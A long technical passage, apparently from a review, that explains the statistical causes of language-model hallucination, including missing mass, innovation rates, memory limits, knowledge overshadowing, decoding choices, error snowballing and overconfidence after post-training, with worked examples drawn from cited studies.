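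Miao and Kearns also offer a version of the lower bound that doesn't require knowing the true distribution. They group statements by their probability under the model and replace the miscalibration with √(KL/2), where the KL divergence compares the groups' shares of the training sample with their shares of the model's output. But the model that recites its error-free corpus is a counterexample. Its output matches the training sample, so the divergence is zero. With a singleton rate of 20% and enough data, the formula would then give a lower bound of nearly 20% on its hallucination rate, although it never hallucinates. As with δ, the comparison has to use texts that the model did not train on.

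### Innovation

Das and Srivastava identify innovation as the property the reciting model lacks. A model innovates if its innovation rate, p̂(U), is above zero, meaning that it gives some probability to statements outside its training data.

In Kalai and Vempala's framework, a model that hallucinates must innovate, because the training data contain no falsehoods to repeat. The converse holds with high probability, because any unseen statement is almost certainly false. In the earlier example with a million facts and a trillion unseen statements, a model that innovates at all also hallucinates with probability at least 99.9999%. Das and Srivastava therefore call innovation an "almost characterization" of hallucination.

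The two rates are also close. With K and U as in the missing-mass bound, and with probability at least 1 − ε,

hallucination rate ≥ p̂(U) × (1 − K/(ε|U|)).

If a model devotes 10% of its output to unseen statements, we can be 99% certain that at least 9.999% of its output is false. If we want to be 99.9999% certain, the lower bound drops to p̂(U)/(K + 1), which here is about one statement in ten million. The proof of this second bound covers two cases. If the model spreads its probability over many unseen statements, it mostly produces false ones, because so few are facts. If it puts a large share of its probability on one unseen statement, that statement is almost certainly false.

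Giving up calibration helps only if it lowers the innovation rate. The bound in terms of innovation also doesn't depend on the size of the corpus, and Das and Srivastava conclude that more data alone can't eliminate hallucination once a model innovates. By contrast, one version of Kalai and Vempala's bound, which doesn't assume that all unseen statements have the same expected probability, has an error term that grows with the corpus. In our example, that version guarantees nothing once the corpus reaches a million documents, so it doesn't rule out that a large enough corpus would end hallucination.

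More data usually reduces the missing mass, and a calibrated model then produces fewer new statements. If a larger corpus lowers the missing mass from 20% to 5%, the hallucination rate of a calibrated model can also fall to about 5%. The argument rules out a model that keeps producing new statements at the same rate and gets them right merely because it was trained on more data. Das and Srivastava apply the same reasoning to search. They count the documents a system can retrieve as part of its corpus, and the system still hallucinates if it goes beyond this enlarged corpus.

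A repeat of Miao and Kearns's bigram experiment used invented biographies and models that predicted each entry from between one and four preceding entries. The innovation and hallucination rates were identical, as expected, because a random recombination of names, dates and employers is almost never true. Models that used at least three preceding entries had low innovation rates.

Outside such data, the definition is less useful. "Emil was born on 3 May" and "Emil's birthday is 3 May" are different strings, so a model that has read one and writes the other counts as innovating. To deal with paraphrases, Das and Srivastava also tried a semantic innovation rate, which counts a statement as new only if a program that compares meanings rates its similarity to every training statement below 0.95. On the customer reviews from their other experiment, this rate tracked the judges' verdicts too. It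 might fail on arbitrary facts, because the program could easily rate "3 May" and "4 May" as nearly the same statement. A model also innovates without hallucinating when it works out a correct sum that no training document contains.

### Why true examples are not enough

If the data contain clues to which unseen statements are true, as in arithmetic, a learner can use them and need not choose between reciting and guessing. Wu, Grama and Szpankowski (2025) show in *No Free Lunch* that a set of true examples can't guarantee that this works, even if the learner has only two models to choose from and one of them makes practically no errors.

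In one hypothetical world, every claim about rivers is true, but only a few million claims about mountains are true, and vastly more are false. In a second world, rivers and mountains are swapped. The training text is truthful in both worlds, and is half about rivers and half about mountains. Two models make random claims, one about rivers and the other about mountains. In the first world, the river model is always right and the mountain model is almost always wrong. In the second, the mountain model is always right and the river model is almost always wrong.

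The learner can tell the two worlds apart only by how claims repeat. In the first world, the true claims about mountains come from a limited stock, so they repeat sooner than those about rivers. But with 1,000 training texts and a stock of more than two million claims, the chance that any claim occurs twice is below one in four. If none does, the texts from the two worlds look exactly alike. So whatever rule the learner follows, in at least one world it picks the bad model with a probability of more than one in three. Collecting more text doesn't remove the problem, because for any amount of text, a large enough stock makes repetition just as unlikely.

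This worst case is constructed to defeat a learner that must pick from a fixed list, and it doesn't show that the models developers train have the same weakness. A learner that may output any distribution can always reproduce its training data. Wu and colleagues therefore add a second requirement, that the model be as informative as the source, for instance by giving at least as much probability to statements outside the training data as the source does.

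Both requirements can hold if the learner knows something about the set of true statements in advance. Wu and colleagues assume that this set belongs to a family with a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of statements for which the family contains every combination of true and false. If the true statements all have the form "k is below the limit", with one unknown limit, the dimension is 1, because if 7 is below the limit, so is 6. For birthdays, the dimension is the number of people, because if one date is proposed for each person, any combination of the proposals could be right.

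The learner then keeps every set of facts in the family that fits the training text, and chooses the most informative distribution that would seldom err under any of them. In the earlier example with 2, 4, 8 and 16, it would keep producing powers of two until a number such as 6 appeared, and only then switch to even numbers in general. The number of examples that guarantees success is roughly proportional to the VC dimension, and for some families no learner can succeed with fewer. For birthdays, the guarantee therefore requires more data with each additional person, whereas a rule with a few unknown quantities needs only a few examples. Kalai and colleagues likewise describe arbitrary facts as a special case of high VC dimension.

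The result does more to identify the kind of help developers need than to show how to get it. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their learning rule is computationally inefficient, and nobody knows a simple family that contains the set of all true sentences. They compare the assumption to post-training with human feedback, in which a second model, trained on people's judgements, scores the responses. Those judgements can indicate that a statement is false, which a corpus of true statements never does directly.

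### False statements in the corpus

The theorems so far all assume truthful training text. Real text contains errors, so a model that matches its source more closely can become less accurate. In the earlier example, 30% of writers repeat the myth about brains. A model that gives the myth a probability of 10% has a KL divergence of 0.154 nats from this source. If further training raises the probability to 20%, the divergence falls to 0.028 nats, and at 30% it reaches zero. The loss falls at each step because the model is learning how often writers repeat the myth, but its error rate triples.

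Kalai and colleagues regard this cause of errors as too obvious to need a formal treatment. They cite several studies, the most recent from 2025, in which models repeated falsehoods from their training data. The best known is TruthfulQA (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022), a test of "how models mimic human falsehoods". They also note that post-training reduces some of these errors, especially common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. That is plausible, because popular myths are limited in number and much easier to find than wrong birthdays of obscure people.

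Careless mistakes in the training data also affect rare facts more. Suppose each mention of a birthday has an independent 10% chance of being wrong. If the corpus mentions a person's birthday once, a model that has memorised the mention will be wrong 10% of the time. With three mentions, greedy decoding can return a wrong date only if at least two of them are wrong, so it errs in at most 2.8% of cases. But sampling from a model that reproduces the frequencies of the mentions still gives a wrong date 10% of the time on average, however many mentions there are.

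This calculation doesn't apply to myths, because the people who repeat them copy from each other. A thousand mentions of a myth may go back to a single mistake. Repetition makes the myth look like one of the best-supported statements in the corpus, and neither the singleton rate nor the number of relevant documents indicates that it is false.

### Outdated facts

Some training text was true when it was written but is now out of date. *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science*, a guide for researchers, lists outdated information, along with errors and biases, among the things a model picks up from its training data. People expect a model to be ignorant of events after its knowledge cutoff, the date its corpus ends, but it can also give outdated answers about changes that took place before then.

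Suppose a prime minister left office three months before the training cutoff, after ten years in the job, and writers named the sitting prime minister equally often each month. The corpus contains 120 months of text naming the former prime minister and three months naming the new one. If a model that follows these frequencies is asked who the prime minister is, with no date given, it names the new one in 3 out of 123 replies, or about 2.4%. The correct answer is in the data, and no sentence in the corpus was false when it was written. Adding an archive of old newspapers would lower the share further.

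Facts from just before the cutoff are rare in the training data because few people had time to write about them. The Good–Turing estimate, which is based on the number of singletons, doesn't cover changes after the cutoff because it assumes that the next item comes from the same distribution as the corpus. A search tool helps in both cases if it finds a current page and the model bases its answer on that page rather than on its own probabilities.

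### Unfamiliar prompts

Users may also ask different questions from those in the corpus, while the singleton rate weights every prompt by how often it occurs in training. The base model that had learned 800 of 1,000 birthdays gave false answers to almost 20% of the source's questions. If half of its users' questions are about the other 200 people, because the learned dates are easy to look up elsewhere, the same model's error rate in use is about 50%.

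If no prompt is more than k times as frequent among users as in the source, the error rate in use is at most k times the error rate on the source's questions. For example, if k is 10, an error rate of 2% on the source's questions could rise to 20% in use.

There is no such limit for a prompt that never occurs in the source. The cross-entropy is an average over prompts from the source, so the model's reply to a prompt with zero probability does not affect it. That reply depends entirely on how the model generalises from other prompts. Kalai and colleagues give the example of asking whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, which may be unlikely in the training data and may cause certain models to answer incorrectly. Ordinary text often describes lead as heavy and feathers as light, and a model that follows this pattern will answer "lead".

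The training data can contain a fact even if the prompt used to ask for it is new. An obituary may state that somebody was born on the third of May, though nobody has ever asked for that person's birthday in the form DD-MM. The birthday is then in the corpus if we count statements, but missing if we count prompts. We can't tell from the prompt count alone whether the model will give 03-05 a high probability.

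## Wrong probabilities for facts the data contain

Suppose the training data state three times that somebody was born on 3 May and contain no evidence for another date. An ideal reasoner with these data would give 3 May nearly all the probability, but a trained model may not. It can give a false date, such as a namesake's birthday, more probability than the true one. It can also rank 3 May first but still spread most of its probability over false dates. In both cases p̂(E), the probability the model gives to errors, is high.

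### What a model can't represent

Kalai and colleagues use a trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two, to show that no amount of data helps a model that can't represent the answer. Their two prompts are "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", and the possible endings are "her mind" and "his mind". Both prompts end in "out of", so the model must give "her" the same probability q after each. Its error rate is then 1 − q on the "She" prompt and q on the "He" prompt, which averages to 1/2 for any q if the prompts are equally common.

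The example illustrates a theorem about questions with C possible answers, exactly one of which is valid (so abstention doesn't count as valid). Take all the classifiers we can build from one kind of model by applying a threshold to its probabilities, and let opt be the lowest error rate that any of them achieves on the is-it-valid problem. Then

p̂(E) ≥ 2(1 − 1/C) × opt.

A classifier built from a trigram model must classify "her mind" the same way after both prompts, so it is wrong half the time. With C = 2 and opt = 1/2, the bound is 1/2. A model would need eight words of context to connect "her" with "She". A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10³² contexts of that length, far too many for a corpus to cover.

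Today's models can use thousands of words of context and handle such pronouns easily, but they have other limits, such as the softmax bottleneck. A model turns the context into a list of numbers. To score a token, it multiplies each number by the matching number in the token's own fixed list and adds the products. Suppose each list has only one number, and the fixed numbers are −1 for "Monday", 0 for "Tuesday" and 1 for "Wednesday". If the context's number is positive, "Wednesday" gets the highest score, and if it is negative, "Monday" does. "Tuesday" can never get a probability above 1/3, however often it is the answer in the data. Real models have thousands of numbers per list, so we can't infer from this example how many falsehoods the bottleneck causes in them.

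Letter counting is a better documented case. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in DEEPSEEK. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, spells the word letter by letter and counts reliably. Kalai and colleagues conclude that, if the two models had similar training data, R1 is the better model for this task.

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, give a theoretical reason why writing out the steps helps. A transformer, the kind of network behind today's chatbots, can do only a limited amount of computation for each token. If some widely held conjectures in complexity theory are true, that isn't enough to decide whether a sufficiently large number is prime, or whether a chain of flights connects two cities on a sufficiently large map. A chatbot that starts its reply with "Yes" or "No" has to decide within the computation for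 that one token.

### Too many facts for the memory

A model may also have too little room for the facts it has seen. Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, imagine a learner that sees the answers to M of N questions and has B bits of memory to keep them in. Each question has K equally likely answers, and no answer gives a clue to another. Their lower bound on the error rate over all N questions is

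(M/N) δ*(B/M) + (1 − M/N)(1 − 1/K).

The second term is the cost of guessing on questions whose answers the learner never saw. The first is new: δ*(r) is the lowest possible error rate on seen facts when the memory has r bits for each of them. It is the value of D that solves

r = log₂ K − h(D) − D log₂(K − 1),

where h(D) = −D log₂ D − (1 − D) log₂(1 − D). With ten possible answers, perfect recall takes log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits per fact, so 160 bits hold 48 facts. The table gives the lowest possible error rates for a 160-bit memory and 5,000 questions.

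| Facts seen | Bits per fact | Error on seen facts | Error on all 5,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.20 | 1.1% | 89.1% |
| 500 | 0.32 | 65.3% | 87.5% |
| 2,000 | 0.08 | 78.7% | 85.5% |

More training facts lower the overall error rate slightly, but the learner gets wrong most of the facts it has seen. With 1,000 facts, increasing the memory from 640 to 2,560 bits cuts the minimum error on seen facts from 53.1% to 9.6%.

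A learner that has to answer every question does better by storing all 500 facts imperfectly than by keeping 48 intact and forgetting the rest. The optimal code, which stores all 500, gets about 173 right, while a learner that keeps 48 and guesses on the other 452 gets about 93 right in total. However, the learner using the optimal code doesn't know which 327 of its answers are false. The learner with 48 intact facts could abstain on the others and make no errors, but it would have to remember which 48 it kept. If they can be any 48 of the 5,000 questions, that takes about 387 bits, more than twice its whole memory. The theorem doesn't count these bits because Wang and colleagues assume the learner knows which questions it has seen without using any memory.

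They looked for the same pattern in real models by fine-tuning four Qwen3 and DeepSeek models on invented pairs of a name and a digit. They used LoRA, a method that keeps the original parameters fixed and trains a small set of added ones. As the number of pairs grew, the error rate on trained pairs rose towards the 90% expected from guessing, but it rose later when there were more added parameters. The models began to fail on paraphrased questions with fewer pairs than on questions in the trained form. The error rate rose later when several questions depended on the same fact.

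The pattern fits the theory, but a fine-tuned model can fail long before its memory is full. In *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, Guo and Li (2026) found that small transformers trained from scratch stored about 2 bits per parameter, whereas LoRA adapters stored only 0.17 to 0.27. At 2 bits per parameter, Llama 3.1 405B could store about 95 billion birthdays if it stored nothing else. They argue that the share of capacity available for such facts is far smaller, because training discourages pure memorisation and grammar and reasoning, which reduce the loss more, take priority.

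Their own theorem explains why a shortage of memory should produce confident falsehoods instead of plain forgetting. A model sees a list of facts and gives every plausible statement a confidence between 0 and 1 that it is on the list. Anything off the list counts as false, even if it happens to be true, so no fact is missing from the data. Facts are rare among the plausible statements and follow no pattern. Guo and Li prove that, for a given memory, the lowest log loss comes from giving every fact the same high confidence, giving most non-facts zero, and giving a fraction q of the non-facts exactly the confidence of a fact. With b bits per fact,

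q = 2⁻ᵇ.

Suppose a clerk has a list of facts and keeps only a b-bit summary of each. Every fact on the list matches a summary, but a random statement that isn't on the list also matches one with a probability of about 2⁻ᵇ. At 10 bits per fact, that is about one unlisted statement in 1,024. If a person's birthday isn't on the list, the chance that at least one of the 365 possible dates matches is about 30%. Raising the confidence threshold can't remove these errors, because any threshold that excludes them also excludes the facts.

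In one test, Guo and Li trained small transformers to recognise 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. Some strings outside this set scored as high as those in it. The scores were less sharply divided than the theorem predicts, but the information they carried was within about 12% of the theoretical minimum for the errors made. A fine-tuned Qwen model came within 14–22% of the minimum on random numbers and on real ISBNs, the numbers that identify books. All these models trained on statements labelled true or false. Ordinary pretraining has no such labels, so the theorem describes a model's judgement of a statement more directly than the text it generates.

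### When a frequent pattern displaces a rarer fact

*The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model that answered "Kim Jong Un" when asked for a famous singer in North Korea. "North Korea" is so strongly associated with its leader that the word "singer" hardly affects the answer.

Much the same group had measured the effect a year earlier. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned several models on invented facts, some of a common kind and some of a rare kind, and varied the ratio between them. Their relative hallucination rate is the probability of the common answer to a rare prompt, divided by its probability where it is correct. If a model gives the common answer to 90% of the common prompts and 45% of the rare ones, the rate is 50%. These are the results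 for questions about the time and place of events:

| Model | Time, 10:1 | Time, 100:1 | Place, 10:1 | Place, 100:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 45.7% | 70.5% | 51.2% | 74.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 36.6% | 59.4% | 49.8% | 70.5% |
| GPT-J-6B | 24.0% | 45.9% | 28.8% | 76.0% |
| Phi-2-2.8B | 23.1% | 50.1% | 32.6% | 67.9% |
| Pythia-410M | 16.5% | 26.3% | 30.4% | 60.0% |

The imbalance should not affect a model that matches p(r|c), because the full prompt determines the answer however rare the prompt is. But it does affect how much a model can reduce its loss by learning to use the distinguishing word. A model that ignores this word and follows the overall frequencies has an excess loss of 0.305 nats per answer at 10:1, but only 0.056 at 100:1, even though at 100:1 it is wrong on 99% of the rare prompts. Raising weight decay, a penalty on large parameters that discourages memorisation, also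 raised the hallucination rate.

The 2025 paper expresses these observations as a law in which the relative hallucination rate, R, rises linearly with the logarithm of each of three quantities: the ratio of common to rare examples, the length of the prompt relative to its distinguishing part, and the size of the model. For the ratio P, for example, R = α log(P/P₀), where α and P₀ are constants. The researchers fitted the law to models trained from scratch on random tokens and used it to predict the hallucination rates of fine-tuned models on ordinary-language tasks, with an average relative error of 8.0%.

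One of their examples shows the effect of length. GPT-4o correctly gave a dead cat in Schrödinger's box no chance of being alive, but it answered 50% when a longer description of the box surrounded the word "dead". The claim that this error becomes more common as models grow has weaker support. In the 2024 experiments on random tokens, the average rate for the Pythia models was 77.3% at 160 million parameters, 78.4% at a billion and 82.1% at 2.8 billion, and at 100:1 the largest of them did better than the smallest. A linear law must also break down at some point, because the rate measures how often one answer replaces another and so can't exceed 100%, which Llama-2-7B had already reached on those tokens. A higher rate also wouldn't show that larger models know fewer rare facts, because it counts only this one mistake, and the study of long-tail knowledge found that larger models know more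 of them.

A prompt contains many overlapping cues, and Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, tried to find the ones responsible for a given falsehood. They look at subsequences, which are tokens in their original order but not necessarily next to each other. The association between a subsequence s of the prompt and a phrase o in the output is

Ψ(o, s) = log [P(o appears | s is in the prompt) / P(o appears)].

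If a phrase appears in 1% of all outputs and in 20% of those whose prompt contains s, then Ψ = log 20, or about 3. If we assume for simplicity that the cues act independently, their associations add up. When the true and false answers are about equally common overall, the false one is more likely if its total is larger. In one example, the model must complete the name of a successful singer born in New York, starting from "El". The right answer is Elvis Crespo, but adding that the singer never watched *The Lion King* makes Elton John more likely, because John composed songs for the film.

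To test a suspected trigger, the researchers kept it, replaced the rest of the prompt in four different ways and checked whether the same falsehood came back. With half of the tokens kept, the falsehood returned in an average of 46.5% of cases for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 42.5% for Olmo-7B. The best existing methods for identifying influential words reached 19.8% and 27.5%. The comparison favours the new method because it searches for subsequences that bring the falsehood back, while the others rank words within a single prompt. Still, the falsehoods often survived changes to the rest of the prompt. GPT-4o wrongly said that a link to the preprint server arXiv led to a well-known paper on the Adam algorithm, and repeated the error when the words around the link were gibberish.

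Olmo's training corpus is public, so Sun and colleagues could also count how often documents containing a trigger contained the false phrase. These frequencies had a 0.72 correlation with how often the model reproduced the falsehood. This supports the view that the associations come from the data, although two phrases can appear in the same document without either prompting the other.

### From probabilities to words

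Most systems offer settings between greedy decoding and plain sampling. Temperature, T, raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1, so a low temperature favours the most probable token and a high one evens out the differences. Truncation removes unlikely tokens before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, and nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities reach a chosen total. The table gives the error rate for three distributions over birthdays, treating each date as a single token.

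| Decoding | True date 0.60, one false date 0.40 | True date 0.40, one false date 0.60 | True date 0.30, seventy false dates 0.01 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 40% | 60% | 70% |
| Temperature 2 | 45% | 55% | 93% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 31% | 69% | 7% |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 40% | 60% | 3% |
| Nucleus, total 0.5 | 0% | 100% | 40% |
| Greedy | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Lowering the temperature or truncating the distribution helps most in the last column, where the true answer has the highest probability and the rest is scattered across other answers. Both make things worse in the middle column, where a false answer ranks first, because they can't change which answer ranks first and they make the model give that answer more consistently.

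Greedy decoding can also produce a false answer when the true one can be worded in several ways. Suppose a model assigns the true date a probability of 0.6, divided equally between "3 May", "May 3" and "the third of May", and assigns a false date 0.4 in a single wording. Each wording of the true date then has a probability of only 0.2, so the false date is the most probable response even though the true date is more probable overall.

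Changing the order of the answers requires further information, which Zhang and colleagues (2025) get by running the prompt a second time without the word that the model seems to overlook. Suppose the prompt asks for a famous African researcher in machine learning, and the model assigns a probability of 0.5 to Yoshua Bengio, who doesn't fit the description, and 0.1 to a correct name. Without "African", the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.01. The program compares the ratios, 0.5/0.6 and 0.1/0.01, and picks the correct name because "African" made it ten times as likely. On the researchers' synthetic test of overshadowing, this method raised the share of correct answers from 20.8% to 46.8% for a Llama model and from 21.6% to 49.5% for Mistral. The models had evidently stored some of the rare facts that greedy decoding failed to produce, though more than half of the answers were still wrong.

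### Continuing from a mistake

In pretraining, a model predicts each token from real text, but when it generates, it predicts from text it has written itself, which may include mistakes found nowhere in the corpus. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. The training loss doesn't constrain what the model writes after such a mistake, just as it doesn't for prompts that never occur in the source, so the model's predictions may be poor.

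A mistake can also spread when every later prediction is correct given the text before it. If the corpus always gives the right zodiac sign for a date, a model that has written "3 June" for a person born on 3 May will then call the person a Gemini instead of a Taurus.

"How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball" (Zhang et al., 2023) tested whether chatbots defend their mistakes with claims that they would otherwise reject. The researchers gave GPT-4 and the ChatGPT of the time three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions: whether a number is prime, whether a US senator from a given state attended a given college, and whether a series of flights connects two cities. GPT-4 opened with "Yes" or "No" 95.67% of the time and ChatGPT 98.40%. Only 16.6% of GPT-4's answers and 39.87% of ChatGPT's were correct, and the models justified every wrong one. For example, GPT-4 said that 9677 is not prime because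 it equals 13 × 745 (which is 9685). When the researchers asked each model about its own false claims in a new session, GPT-4 rejected 87.03% of them and ChatGPT 67.37%.

So the models often had the information to reject a claim they had just made. But the percentages could partly reflect a habit of answering "No". All questions within each set had the same right answer, so a model with this habit on questions about primes would score very badly on that set. In the second round, the right reply was to reject the claim, so a tendency to say no would raise the score.

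Raising the temperature to 0.6 or 0.9 left the error rates about the same. Adding the instruction "Let's think step by step" removed all errors on the senators and cut the error rates to at most 10% on the primes and 30% on the flights. Of GPT-4's remaining errors, 94.90% involved snowballing, now from an early mistake in the reasoning.

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, split longer answers into separate claims, checked each one, and compared the claims that followed true and false ones. In the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be false after a false claim as after a true one. The ratio rose with model size and reached 1.71 at 8 billion parameters. A difficult subject could produce runs of false claims without one causing the next, so Chakrabarti repeated the comparison on answers that contained both true and false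 claims, and the pattern remained. This only partly rules out difficulty as the explanation, because a single answer can have easy and difficult passages.

An intervention gives stronger evidence that early errors cause later ones. While a model was writing, a larger model scored its candidate tokens. Where the two disagreed strongly, the intervention shifted probability away from the tokens with unusual disagreement while keeping the average disagreement constant. This cut the share of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 35–74% across six models. Intervening only between a false claim and the next claim prevented 21–60% of the second errors. But the larger model's own knowledge also affects the choice of words, so some of the improvement may not come from breaking a chain of errors.

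Chakrabarti's figures don't support the opening claim of his abstract, that "Bigger language models are less reliable". On one set of questions, the error rate at the start of an answer was 63.0% for the smallest Qwen3 model and 11.1% for the largest, which has 32 billion parameters. By the end of the answer, the rate had risen by 13.9% of its starting value in the small model, to about 72%, and by 152.8% in the large one, to about 28%. The large model's error rate rose more, but it was still much lower at the end.

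### The compounding argument

A popular argument holds that long answers are bound to contain errors. If each token has a 0.1% chance of being an error, a 500-token answer has a probability of 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.61, of containing none, so 39% of such answers contain at least one. At 5,000 tokens, more than 99% do.

The arithmetic is right if errors are independent, equally likely at every token and never corrected. Without independence, the average error rate only loosely constrains how many answers contain an error. An average of 0.1% per token is half an error per 500-token answer, which could mean that half of all answers contain one error each, or that one answer in a thousand is wrong at every token and the rest are correct.

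Snowballing makes errors cluster, so flawless answers are more common at a given average error rate. In the 8-billion-parameter model in Chakrabarti's study, a claim is false with probability 0.29 after a true claim and about 0.50 after a false one. If the truth of each claim depends only on the truth of the one before, 36.5% of claims are false in the long run. An answer with ten claims is then entirely true 2.9% of the time, compared with 1.1% if errors were independent. Flawed answers also contain more errors on average than they would if errors were independent.

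Correction matters more. If a model corrects nine in ten of its errors before it finishes, the share of 500-token answers that still contain an error falls from 39% to about 5%. Longer answers can even have fewer errors, since the extra tokens may contain the working. DeepSeek-R1 counts letters more reliably than V3 because it writes more, and GPT-4 and ChatGPT made far fewer mistakes on questions about primes and flights when they reasoned before answering. The argument that errors compound with length fits a biography of an obscure person, where each new sentence adds another fact to get wrong, better than a calculation that the model can check.

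## Overconfidence and what later training does to probabilities

A model can abstain at the right moments only if its confidence separates answers that are likely to be right from those that aren't. Pretraining tends to make a base model's confidence accurate, but post-training often makes it too high. Most tests of language models don't correct this, because they give points for a lucky guess and none for "I don't know".

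### Measuring overconfidence

A model is overconfident if it gives its answers more probability than the rate at which they are right. To measure this, we can sort a large number of answers into bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average size of the difference, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

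ECE = Σ (n_b/n) × |confidence in bin b − share right in bin b|,

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and n is the total. Here is an invented example with 1,000 answers.

| Average confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Difference | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 500 | 400 | 0.80 | +0.15 | 0.075 |
| 0.75 | 300 | 180 | 0.60 | +0.15 | 0.045 |
| 0.55 | 200 | 130 | 0.65 | −0.10 | 0.020 |

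The ECE is 0.14. The model is overconfident in the first two bins and underconfident in the third. Its average confidence is 0.81 and its accuracy is 0.71, so overall it is overconfident by 0.10. The ECE is larger because underconfidence in one bin doesn't cancel overconfidence in another. With all the answers in a single bin, the ECE would drop to 0.10, so the result depends on the choice of bins.

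Results for Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 expert-level questions, include each model's calibration error as well as its accuracy. When Kalai and colleagues reviewed them, all reported accuracies were below 30%, and most models had calibration errors above 70%. A model that answers a quarter of the questions correctly and gives a confidence of 100% every time has a calibration error of 75%, so these models must have given high confidence for most of their wrong answers.

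### Probabilities, agreement and words

A model's confidence can be measured by the probability it assigns to its answer, the agreement among repeated samples, or the certainty stated in its reply. These three measures can differ widely for the same question.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, give the example of a model that, when asked for the capital of France, may answer "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". If these replies have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, the model names Paris with probability 0.9, although no single string has a probability above 0.4. Agreement across samples reflects the 0.9, because about 45 of 50 samples will name Paris. Nakkiran and colleagues call the probability of the most common meaning the semantic confidence.

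When a model reasons before it answers, the probability it assigns to its final answer can also differ from how often it gives that answer across runs. Suppose its reasoning arrives at 12 in 60% of runs and at 15 in the other 40%. Once the reasoning has arrived at either number, the model assigns that number a probability close to 1 in the final answer. Judged by that probability alone, the model looks nearly certain in every run, even though the runs disagree.

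Stated confidence is a third quantity, since the model generates the words "I'm certain" as it does any other text. Kalai and colleagues point out that accurate statements of confidence would often sound odd, as in "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th."

### Scattered guesses and concentrated errors

A wrong birthday can come from a p̂ spread evenly over 365 dates or from one that puts 0.95 on a single false date. In the first case, two samples agree once in 365 tries, so asking again almost always reveals the guess. In the second, they agree about 90% of the time, so the repetition looks like confirmation.

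To find concentrated errors, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, first selected trivia questions that a model answered correctly in one greedy attempt and all five sampled ones. They then asked the same questions after a harmless preamble, which was either a child's request for help with a school project or a text with deliberate spelling mistakes about two students taking a test. After the child's request, and with doubtful cases removed, the base model Mistral-7B gave 691 wrong and 18,916 right answers to TriviaQA questions. The instruction-tuned version gave 1,338 wrong and 16,512 right.

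The researchers measured certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, its lead over the second most probable token, and semantic entropy, which is low when most of the probability goes to one meaning. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers still counted as certain. About 20% of the wrong answers had a first-token probability of at least 0.5 in base Mistral and at least 0.9 in the instruction-tuned version.

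The count of hallucinations includes acceptable answers that the answer key doesn't list, as at least two of the six published examples show. One names Molly Parker as the actor who played the mother in *Lost in Space*. The key has June Lockhart, from the original series, but Parker played the role in the 2018 remake. Another gives "species richness" as the measure of the number of species in an area. The key has "biodiversity", but "species richness" is the usual term in ecology. In a third example, an instruction-tuned model made a clear error, naming J.K. Rowling as the publisher of a Harry Potter book with a probability of 0.99.

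The possibility of an incomplete answer key also weakens an argument that the confident errors aren't noise. For the instruction-tuned Mistral on TriviaQA, the sets of confident errors after the two preambles overlapped by 36%, compared with 8% for random subsets of its errors. An incomplete key could also produce overlap by marking the same correct answers wrong both times. Concentrated errors do exist, but 10–40% may be too high an estimate of their share.

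*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by much the same group, found a share of 9–43%. It also tested whether the model still stored the right answers, using steering, which changes a model's internal activations while it writes. Steering removed up to 22% of the errors on questions the model had answered correctly elsewhere, but less than 8% of those on questions it had never got right. This supports the view that the two groups of errors have different causes.

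A program that declines to answer whenever the model seems unsure will still let through errors where the model puts most of its probability on a wrong answer. A stricter threshold also blocks correct answers, many of which have low certainty. All the models in these two studies had between 7 and 27 billion parameters, so the percentages may not apply to today's largest models.

### Calibration before and after post-training

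In 2023, OpenAI measured GPT-4's calibration on multiple-choice questions before and after reinforcement learning, in which the model generates responses and an algorithm raises the probability of those that earn a high reward. Kalai and colleagues reprint the results in their 2025 paper to contrast the well-calibrated base model with models after post-training. The measurements don't cover answers in a model's own words.

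Nakkiran and colleagues filled this gap with more than 650 experiments on Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used two sets of math problems and two sets of factual questions. For each question, they drew 50 responses by plain sampling, grouped them by meaning, and checked whether the most common meaning was right. The share of responses with that meaning is the model's semantic confidence. A model is calibrated in this sense if, for example, it is right on 70% of the questions where its semantic confidence is 70%.

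Base models that answered immediately, in a word or a sentence, were well calibrated in nearly all experiments, and the small ones did about as well as the large ones. Many of the post-trained models were not well calibrated, and most of these were overconfident.

Their explanation extends the rescaling argument for δ to groups of responses with the same meaning. Suppose a model is right on only 60% of the questions on which it has 70% semantic confidence. If it lowered the probability of every wording of its favourite answer until they added up to 0.6, its cross-entropy on these questions would fall by

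0.6 log(0.6/0.7) + 0.4 log(0.4/0.3) ≈ 0.023 nats.

Pretraining should produce such an easy improvement. But a model writes one token at a time, so to make the adjustment it must estimate, before the first token, how likely it is to end up with each answer. Nakkiran and colleagues proved the link between calibration and the loss, and gave partial theoretical support for the other steps.

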